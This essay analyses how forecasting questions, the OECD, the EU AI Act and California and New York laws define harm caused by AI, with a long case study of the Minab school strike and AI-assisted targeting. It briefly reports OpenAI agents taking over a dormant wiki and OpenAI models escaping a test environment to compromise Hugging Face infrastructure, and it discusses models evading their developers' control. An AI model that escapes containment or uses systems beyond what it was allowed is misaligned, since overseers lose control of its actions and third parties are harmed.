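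A question can depend even more on what people believe caused a disaster. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters whether people would "widely" attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question resolved No, as nearly all the forecasters expected. With this wording, the resolver doesn't have to investigate, but the question misses any attack whose victims never learn that the attacker used AI.

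### Adding deaths across unrelated systems

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* has a strict rule about cause but a loose one about counting. The AI's actions must be unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators. Deaths from human decisions, such as in war, do not count if AI was merely a tool or an assistant. All deaths that qualify are added together, even if different systems caused them, as long as they occur within 365 days. If a hospital system killed 400,000 people in January and a water-treatment system killed 600,000 in November, the total would reach 1 million. Neither disaster would be large enough under a rule that required all the deaths to come from the same source.

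The rule about prediction can exclude most of the deaths from a long-running fault. Once a fault has killed people, the operators know about it, and if they leave the system running they are ignoring a known risk. If a fault killed 10,000 people a week for two years, perhaps only the first few weeks' deaths would be unpredictable, so a disaster that killed over a million people might add only about 30,000 to the total. But a hundred different faults that each killed 10,000 people within a year, and that operators then promptly repaired, would resolve the market.

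The bridge would probably add no deaths to the year's total, because the engineer decided to build it and used the AI as an assistant. A resolver who thought the engineer's approval was a formality could add the 120 deaths, though they would make no practical difference to the total.

### Catastrophes on a global scale

Some questions count only disasters larger than nearly any on record. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) defines a global catastrophe as one in which the human population falls by at least 10% within five years. One question in the series is whether such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to an AI failure, meaning that it results "principally from the deployment" of one or more AI systems.

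"Principally", like "primary cause", requires the resolver to rank the causes. With "deployment", a literal resolver might exclude the scenario that worries many researchers most, in which a system escapes from a laboratory during training, because that system has not been deployed in the usual sense. In the bridge example, deployment is clear enough, since the city used the system to design the bridge, but whether the collapse resulted principally from that use or from the failed inspection is a matter of opinion.

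The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a threshold similar to Metaculus's but counts deaths differently. The survey it reports defines a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than a tenth of the people alive at its start. The world has roughly 8.2 billion people, with about 130 million births and 60 million deaths in an ordinary year, so its population would normally grow by 350 million in five years. A catastrophe would therefore have to kill nearly 1.2 billion people to shrink the population by 820 million, as Metaculus requires, if births continued as usual. Under the Institute's definition 820 million deaths are enough, and if the 300 million ordinary deaths count towards that figure, the catastrophe itself needs to kill only about 520 million people.

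The survey's respondents disagreed about what it means for a catastrophe to be related to AI. Those who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main routes without AI remained substantial risks. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of catastrophe this century to AI in a scenario where AI rapidly becomes more capable by 2030, and about 30% in one where progress is slow. Forecasters on Metaculus, who were not asked to assume any speed of progress, put the share at 25% in June 2026. Their individual answers at an earlier date ranged from 10% to 67%.

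Another Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), uses a but-for test instead of ranking causes. It counts events only if they would have been impossible, or extremely unlikely, without substantial AI involvement in the year before. The question comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study that produced 75 questions about AI risk by interviewing 21 AI experts and three forecasters with strong records.

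The one-year limit prevents a resolver from tracing the end of humanity back to some minor use of AI decades earlier, but it also excludes causes that take more than a year to do harm. The bridge collapse would fail this test because the AI finished its work two years earlier, even though the AI was plainly a but-for cause. A flaw that an AI put into the control software of nuclear power stations would also fail if it did no harm for eighteen months.

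### What the prices can show

The table lists forecasts for these questions. The forecasts date from different months, and the number of people who contributed to each ranges from three to several hundred.

| Question | Harm required | Deadline | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction, lower threshold | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% (autumn 2025) | 141 |
| AI malfunction, higher threshold | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% (autumn 2025) | 41 |
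| Eterevsky's market | $1 billion, at $10 million per death | End of 2030 | 71% (October 2025) | 71 |
| Carlini's question | 100 deaths or $100 million in three days | By 2027 | About 35% (December 2025) | 3 |
| AI blamed for deaths | 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | 73% (February 2026) | 6 |
| Rogue AI | 1 million deaths in 365 days | Before 2040 | 15% (February 2026) | 8 |
| AI as the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | Population falls by 10% in five years | Before 2100 | 25% (June 2026) | 468 |
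| AI as a but-for cause | Population falls below 5,000 | Before 2100 | 2% (October 2025) | 76 |

The two malfunction questions are the easiest to compare because they share a deadline and a causal rule and differ only in the threshold. Subtracting the 40% forecast for the higher threshold from the 80% forecast for the lower one gives a 40% chance that some malfunction passes the lower threshold but none passes the higher. Some caution is necessary because only 41 people answered the higher-threshold question, and its forecast was 25% early in 2025, when the other was already at 80%. The subtraction also can't isolate the effect of deaths, since the higher threshold multiplies the deaths by ten and the money by 200.

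Prices for different deadlines within one market are also comparable. In Eterevsky's market, Manifold traders gave a 54% chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2028 and a 71% chance by the end of 2030, which implies a 17% chance that the first one happens in 2029 or 2030.

Most other pairs in the table differ in several respects at once. For any two questions A and B,

P(A) − P(B) = P(A resolves Yes and B No) − P(B resolves Yes and A No)

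Eterevsky's market is at 71% and the market on AI being blamed for 1,000 deaths is at 73%, but these similar prices are no evidence that the differences in wording are unimportant. An AI-led cyberattack that costs $2 billion and kills nobody would resolve only the first market YES. AI weapons that kill 1,000 soldiers as intended in 2033 would resolve only the second YES. For someone who agrees with both prices, the chance that only the second resolves YES is two points higher than the chance that only the first does. That person might put these chances at 5% and 3%, and so think the two questions are nearly the same. But 29% and 27% would fit the prices equally well, and then the questions would be largely about different events.

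Most of these questions also accept financial damage in place of deaths, but at very different rates, which makes them harder to compare. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives $1 million per death in Carlini's question, $10 million in Metaculus's lower malfunction question and $200 million in the higher one. Another Manifold market, with thresholds of 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage, implies $100,000 per death. *Propel AI hands-on session* (Potts, 2025), a worksheet for a forecasting exercise at Stanford, has a question about harm by an autonomous AI "with costs over $1B" but gives no dollar value for a death, so it is unclear whether 120 deaths on a bridge would count toward that total.

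The effect may be very large. The Forecasting Research Institute survey also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is $2 billion per death. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and at most a 25% chance by 2031. Metaculus forecasters gave 80% to their lower malfunction question over nearly the same period as the 2031 forecast, even though its death threshold is twice as high and the survey's respondents had in mind cyberattacks, military systems and deliberate human use of AI as a weapon as well as errors.

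If "AI-driven event" covers any AI malfunction, an event can satisfy Metaculus but not the survey only if it kills fewer than 50 people and does between $1 billion and $100 billion of damage. Somebody who accepted both forecasts would have to give such an event a probability of at least 55%. That is conceivable, since a software failure can cost billions of dollars without killing anyone. The Metaculus question, which seems to be about 100 deaths, would then be mostly about financial damage.

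Alternatively, the two groups may disagree, at least in part. When superforecasters (forecasters with exceptional records) and members of the public answered the survey's question, with identical wording and the same few weeks to answer, their median forecasts were 70% and 35%. This 35-point gap is well short of the 55-point gap between Metaculus and the survey, but it suggests that much of the larger gap could come from who was answering.

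Small markets add further noise. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* repeats the question about a population below 5,000 under a series of conditions. Its two traders gave 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it does not. They gave 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if nobody does. The overall probability must lie between the two figures in each pair, so it can only be 13%, and only if the traders are certain that revenue will keep doubling and that no such shutdown will happen. Metaculus gave 2% for essentially the same question.

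Carlini's question shows another limitation of thin markets. Its three traders put 64% on a worst case below 100 deaths or $100 million, but also 5% on more than 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. Manifold's page gave an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or the equivalent in dollars. Even counted at their upper limits, the lower brackets would contribute fewer than 6,000 of those deaths. The rest depends on the 5% and on the average Manifold assigned to the top bracket, which has no upper limit.

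To isolate the effect of the causal wording, one would ask the same people about the same threshold and deadline and change only the cause. None of these questions does that, though one forecaster's notes come close. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) asked its members for the chance that each of various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. An event could count under several headings, so an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count as AI, as a biological weapon and as the war. Forecasters therefore don't have to choose a primary cause, but adding up the probabilities would count some events more than once.

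Six members answered for AI, with estimates from 1% to 40% and a combined figure of about 10%. At least one was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged under the heading. Another assumed that wars fought with AI did count, and wrote down the calculation. This forecaster saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrived and a 20% chance if it did not:

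0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

The forecaster's examples for the 12% without superintelligence were misuse and war with AI weapons. A question restricted to malfunctions would exclude most of that 12%, and any part of the 28% that came from war or misuse. The same forecaster, with the same beliefs, would then answer roughly 28% or less instead of 40%.

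## How laws and official bodies define harm caused by AI

Legislators and international organisations have also defined harm caused by AI. Most of their definitions exist to make companies report accidents or prepare for them, so copying the wording into a forecasting question can lead to strange answers, even though lawyers have gone over it and public authorities sometimes apply it.

### The OECD's ladder

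The broadest definitions come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that drafts common policy standards. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and laws to arrange harmful events by severity:

- An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses belong here.
- An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.
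- A serious AI incident is one with graver harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources".

This wording settles the dispute over misuse because "use" includes intentional misuse, so a death counts even if the system worked exactly as a poisoner wished. The word "indirectly" broadens the definition further. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects a company's loan application, the company closes, and a former employee who has started drinking causes a fatal crash. The rejection was a but-for cause of the death, and the definition gives a resolver no basis for excluding it, although a court would almost certainly stop tracing causes before the crash.

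The most severe category, AI disaster, has no minimum number of deaths and depends on whether the harm overwhelms a community. If a ferry steered by AI sinks and drowns 30 people, it is probably an AI disaster if they all came from a fishing village of 400, but probably not if they came from a city of ten million. A fault in a drug-checking program that killed 10,000 people a year, a few in each of thousands of towns, might never overwhelm any of those towns and so might never count as a disaster.

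Perset and Aranda adapted this definition from those of the United Nations disaster office and the Red Cross. Relief agencies need to know when a place requires outside help, so it makes sense for them to define a disaster by a community's capacity to cope. That measure is much less useful to forecasters who want to compare AI with wars or earthquakes by the number of deaths. The phrase "may test" also sets a very low bar, and even someone who could see the future would have to ask what it means before judging whether an event qualified.

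### The European Union's serious incident

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, similarly defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Act Incident Notification* points out that any one of these is enough, so a single death qualifies.

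The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is more useful to question writers than the definition itself because it states a causal test. The test is whether the harm would still have happened "in its concrete form" if the system had not malfunctioned. This but-for test counts hastened deaths, because a patient who dies on Monday instead of Friday has suffered a different concrete harm. It also removes only the malfunction, not the whole system, so the natural comparison is with the same system working properly. For the faulty dosing program, a resolver would compare the overdose with the correct dose and could ignore what might have happened if a printed chart or a tired doctor had been used instead.

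The draft's examples of indirect harm include an AI system that wrongly analyses a medical image and leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. In another example, the system labels a patient low-risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. A trained person makes the final decision in both cases, but the draft still treats the AI system as an indirect cause of the harm. Under Carlini's forecasting question, the engineer who signs off an AI's bridge design is to blame, so the doctor probably would be too.

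The draft restricts causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors" by users. Whether an incident involving user error counts therefore depends mostly on which errors the regulator expects. People who supervise a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it carefully, so a regulator could well expect that a nurse might confirm an overdose without reading the screen. The regulator would be less likely to expect a nurse to use the program for a drug it was never built to handle.

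The draft guidance is less clear than the OECD's wording about whether deliberate misuse counts. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a chatbot that gives an attacker the same chemistry lesson it gives students has not deviated from its normal performance. But the draft also covers foreseeable misuse, and attackers are foreseeable users.

The medical image example would seldom lead to a report under this part of the Act, because software that diagnoses patients is normally a medical device, and for AI in medical devices the Act limits these reports to infringements of fundamental rights. The draft applies the same limit to AI that helps to run road traffic or supplies of water, gas and electricity, where other European laws already require reports. The reporting rules do not cover AI inside motor vehicles and aircraft. A forecasting question that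 counted only the deaths companies report under Article 73, the provision that the draft explains, would therefore miss deaths in most of the places where an AI fault could easily kill many people.

### A draft, and a disputed starting date

The guidance still appears to be a draft. *Article 73* required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments that September, and in May 2026 the Commission's page had only the draft.

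It is unclear whether the reporting duty has begun. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" systems, the only ones that Article 73 covers. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

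The list of postponed provisions does not include Article 73. According to Steptoe's law firm note *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments do not change the dates of obligations they do not address. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats the Article 73 duty as in force since August 2026 for AI in several kinds of regulated product, earlier than originally planned.

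But another clause of the omnibus exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed requirements start, unless they significantly change the system's design from then on. This covers every high-risk system on sale today, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On the most natural reading, then, Article 73 formally applies, but hardly any company yet has to report anything under it. A forecasting question about "incidents reported under Article 73 before 2028" would depend on how these rules are interpreted.

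### California and New York

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California added its own requirement that September with SB 53, which covers frontier models (roughly, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) and took effect in January 2026.

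SB 53 does not define an AI disaster. It defines a "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
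- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so a gas attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would pass the "more than 50" threshold.

A model can "materially contribute" to deaths without being their primary cause, and perhaps without being a but-for cause. Suppose a group with its own chemist would have made a nerve agent within two years, and a model's advice shortens this to three months. The group would have attacked anyway, but most people would call the help material. The statute does not specify how much help is enough.

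The law also excludes some risks, including those from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The same answer from a rival's chatbot therefore doesn't count as such a source. Because this exclusion depends on whether similar information is available, it can apply even when the model is a but-for cause of every death, for example if the recipe is in a library book that the attacker would never have found or understood. However, a model that also explained why each failed attempt had failed would be giving the attacker information that the book does not contain.

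Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military strike would not count, whatever the AI contributed to it. A further exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended act largely follows California's definition, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

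Question writers may still find the earlier version's rule about intervening human acts interesting. Harm inflicted by a person counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols.

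Under Hart and Honoré's classic account, a killer's deliberate act would break the chain of causation. Under New York's earlier rule, the chain could survive if the killer's act was foreseeable as a probable consequence and could have been prevented. "Probable" is hard to apply here. When hundreds of millions of people use a model, somebody will almost certainly try to hurt others with it, but any particular attack is very unlikely, so a judge could call the same poisoning probable or improbable.

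The condition about prevention makes sense in a law about developers' duties but would be strange in a forecasting question. Two attacks could each kill 150 people with the same help from similar models, where a simple filter would have blocked the help in the first attack but no known safeguard would have worked in the second. Only the first would count, although AI did as much to cause the second, which is surely more worrying for anyone forecasting what AI will do.

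### Reporting a link and ruling on a cause

A company that must decide whether to report an accident can make two mistakes. It can report an accident that its AI did not cause, or stay silent about one that it did. If p is the probability that the AI was a cause, reporting is the better choice when

p > cost of a false report / (cost of a false report + cost of a missed one)

A false report wastes some officials' time, while a missed one may leave a dangerous system running. If missing a real case is 20 times as bad as filing a false report, the company should report whenever the probability that AI caused the harm is above 1/21, or about 5%. For a resolver, wrongly answering Yes is about as bad as wrongly answering No, so the threshold is 50%. The figure of 20 is invented, but missing a real case is clearly worse than filing a false report, so a good reporting law collects many accidents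 that AI probably did not cause. If an authority received 40 reports and each had a 10% chance of a real link to AI, only about four would have one.

The European rules follow this logic, although they require a probability higher than 5%. Under the draft guidance, the first aim of the reporting duty is to provide an early warning system, and a likely link between the AI system and the harm is enough to require a report. After a death, the company must report within ten days of learning of the incident, which is rarely long enough to establish why a complicated system failed. It may send an incomplete report first.

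Applying the law also takes much less information than resolving a forecasting question. In the hospital example, nobody can say which of the 300 patients the overdose killed. It almost certainly killed somebody, so this uncertainty hardly matters for a legal duty that a single death triggers. But resolving a question with a threshold of 100 deaths requires knowing how many patients the overdose killed.

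To encourage companies to report early, the rules do not treat a report as an admission of fault. Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Many of these developers have signed a code of practice which states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission takes the same position in its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

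In 2026, OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, could not find a part of the legal definition that the event clearly met, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. A forecasting question about whether any company would file a serious incident report in 2026 would still have resolved Yes because of this event.

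Relying on reports can also undercount incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require reports of future ones. Hennis points out that companies have strong commercial reasons to interpret the reporting threshold narrowly.

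Authorities may still know only some of the facts after an incident is reported. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays news from November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, for more details about their recent incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. A resolver who settled the question on the first report would have done so before the Commission knew the number of incidents.

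A resolver may not be able to see the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries. In Europe, the omnibus requires the AI Office to publish certain enforcement decisions about AI systems, but these establish whether a company broke the rules, which does not show whether its system killed anyone.

### What happens when a question borrows a definition of risk

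The forecasting question "Will an AI model pose a catastrophic risk, as defined in SB 53, before 2040?" could resolve Yes without a single injury, because a risk can exist without ever leading to harm. If a developer's tests show that its model could give expert help with a nerve agent and has weak safeguards, a resolver could reasonably say that the risk is already foreseeable and material.

Changing "pose a risk" to "cause the harm described in SB 53" fixes that problem but leaves others. The table applies the official definitions to four invented events, assuming the system in each is a frontier model.

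| Event | OECD serious incident | OECD disaster | EU serious incident | Harm described in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty dosing program, 300 deaths | Yes | Probably not | Yes, but other rules govern the report | No |
| AI-designed bridge collapses, 120 deaths | Yes | Probably not | Yes, unless the engineer's mistake was unexpected | No |
| Nerve-agent attack with a model's expert help, 60 deaths | Yes | Perhaps | Unclear | Yes, unless similar help was public |
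| Model escapes control and does $2 billion of damage to property, no deaths | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

The two events with the most deaths don't count under SB 53. In both, the model made a mistake, but it did not help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack, do anything resembling murder or theft, or escape anyone's control. California's legislators had good reason to leave such accidents out, because they wanted developers of frontier models to plan for a few extreme dangers, and other laws already cover unsafe bridges and medicines. But a reader who saw a 10% forecast of "catastrophic harm from AI" would probably not realize that it excluded a program that poisoned 300 patients.

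The word "foreseeable" is also a problem in a forecasting question. If a model killed thousands of people in a way that nobody had imagined, a literal resolver could decide that the deaths did not count because the risk was not foreseeable. Excluding such deaths from a law is fair to developers, who can hardly prepare for what nobody could foresee, but surprises may be a large part of what forecasters are trying to estimate.

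A question writer could keep the useful parts of California's text by asking, "Before 2040, will a frontier model materially contribute to the deaths of more than 50 people in a single incident?" This version leaves out risk, foreseeability, injuries and the list of dangerous acts. It would count the bridge example if a frontier model designed the bridge. The writer would still have to define how large a contribution is "material" and whether the hospital's two faults count as a single incident.

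## The Minab school strike and the role of AI in a human order

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. American forces were using AI to help choose their targets. The strike killed well over 100 people, so it is a real test case for forecasting questions with a threshold of 100 deaths, and a hard one because people approved the target and fired the missiles.

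Counts of the dead range from 156 to 175 or more, but the difference doesn't matter here. On 10 March the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) gave a reported figure of over 165. Two days later Human Rights Watch (2026) put the toll at 175 or more, and at the end of the month OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) gave a reported 168. Later counts are lower and more detailed. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN mission's second report, in September, counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

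Every death count is above 100, whether or not it includes the unborn child, and all the deaths came from one attack on one building. A resolver therefore doesn't need a same-source rule or an estimate of excess deaths, and only has to decide what caused the strike.

### From an old record to two missiles

Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

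The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes satellite images showing that walls and separate entrances had since divided the school from the compound, and that a playground and sports markings appeared years before the attack. This is the best-supported part of the account, because anyone with the images can check it. According to a preliminary finding that the *New York Times* obtained in March, a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, still listed the school as part of the compound. Later reports in the *Los Angeles Times* and by Bloomberg agree.

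At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst flagged it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

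The next link is the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets, helps staff rank them, and lets staff plan a strike on one screen. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The evidence for this link is the weakest, because it consists of what unnamed people told one news organisation, and the system's logs are not public.

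It is also unclear which part of Maven produced the recommendation. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that runs inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and thinks language models cannot yet make targeting decisions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists both Maven and Claude as "alleged" systems. If Maven found the site by looking up Guard facilities in a table, some resolvers would say that no AI chose this target.

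The next step was human review. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said that military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list and that reviewers check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd would normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. The sources were describing usual practice and could not say whether anyone had asked for a comparison at Minab. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out "target vetting", an optional check of the underlying intelligence, though one former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Bloomberg reported that the military's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

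Finally, somebody ordered the strike. Under American doctrine, commanders decide what to hit, and Bloomberg did not report that software gave or carried out the order. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was judging as an outsider. There is little doubt that the United States fired the missiles. Shalev notes that it is the only country in the war that fires Tomahawks, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

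### How the blame moved

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found American forces likely responsible for the strike (recounted in Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump was still blaming Iran that month.

Among people who accepted that the missiles were American, AI quickly became the main suspected cause. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents. Its 13 March entry, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), described Maven as playing a "central role" in speeding up target selection and linked Maven's recommendations to over 175 deaths. An AI wrote the entry, and a notice on the page says it should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

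Within days the blame had moved to people. The *New York Times* story about the database pointed to intelligence staff, and on 18 March Albergotti reported that the fault lay with the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

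In September some of the blame moved back to AI. Bloomberg's sources described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. In October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's inquiry had been almost finished for months and blamed flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI. It also reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

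The inquiry may also have less evidence than its long delay suggests. CNN reported in July that the military had put off the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Crust News's version of the same story says that nobody ever ordered the review, and it quotes an official as saying that "there was no detailed analysis conducted". Crust News is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but the quote came from CNN's source.

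"Humans, not AI" and "overreliance on AI" conflict less than they appear to. Albergotti mainly explains how the school got onto a list of military targets, long before Maven handled it, while Bloomberg's sources mainly explain why nobody removed it. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on the failure to remove it, because they had been involved in the internal review and spoke six months later. Albergotti's sources knew the usual procedures and some aspects of the campaign. A published report could still attribute a larger or smaller role to Maven than the leaks do.

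### The same war without Maven

Albergotti's experts said that the military would have removed the site from its list if it had identified a school there. The outdated record was therefore a but-for cause of the deaths, and the missing connection between the analyst's tool and the database probably was too.

For Maven, the natural comparison under this test is with staff who plan the same war from the same database by older methods. Those staff would also have had the Guard compound on their list, since Central Command has compiled its list over decades. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. In a campaign of that size, someone would probably have bombed the site eventually.

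But the number of deaths depended on when the missiles hit. They arrived in the opening hour of the war, while children were in class. A strike at night, or a week later, when many parents would have kept their children home, would probably have killed far fewer people. Whether Maven caused these deaths therefore depends on whether planners without it would have hit this site in the first wave.

Let q be the probability that they would have. If a later strike would have killed fewer than 100 people, the probability that Maven was a but-for cause of a disaster on this scale is

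1 − q

Maven reportedly cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose that without Maven planners could have prepared only 40% as many targets for the opening wave, and that the school's place in the queue was random. Then q is 0.4, and there is a 60% probability that Maven was a but-for cause, which is enough for a resolver who needs the claim to be more likely than not.

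But the assumption about chance is doubtful. A fixed site that has been on file for decades is among the easiest targets to prepare, and a Guard base close to the Strait of Hormuz is an obvious choice for the first morning. If q is 0.8 for these reasons, the probability falls to 20%. No public evidence comes close to settling the value of q, and the Pentagon's report may not settle it either, because investigators usually study the strike that happened rather than how the war would have gone with slower software.

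### Overreliance as a cause

Maven could also have contributed by making people check targets less carefully. An officer who has hundreds of targets to review in a day, rather than ten, has less time to look for reasons to doubt each one, and may assume that somebody has already checked them if the system that produced them is usually right. At Minab that assumption would have been false, since Maven's recommendation apparently repeated the information in the old record. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow.

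The probability-of-causation formula shows what one would need to know. Suppose that careful reviewers would miss a school like this one 40% of the time, and that reviewers who trust Maven too much would miss it 80% of the time. The relative risk is 2, and the chance that overreliance caused the failure is

(2 − 1) / 2 = 50%

These figures are invented. Staff had reviewed this building several times without correcting the record, which is a good reason to think the first figure is too low. If careful reviewers would have missed the school 90% of the time, replacing them with reviewers who never caught anything would raise the risk only from 90% to 100%, and the probability of causation would be one in ten. But the earlier reviews may have been routine, and an officer about to authorise a missile has more reason to look closely.

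Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in past operations "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the strike, but that it amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions under which people exercise judgement. If this is right, Maven was a contributing cause even though it added no false information.

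Overreliance on AI could count either as harm caused by AI or as human error. The word itself describes a human failing. But under the classic legal account, a later person's carelessness does not break the chain of causation, so Maven would still be part of the cause even if officers trusted it too much. Carlini's question of who is at fault would lead to the opposite answer, because an engineer who approves a bridge designed by an AI takes the blame for it, and a commander who approves a target chosen by an AI presumably does too.

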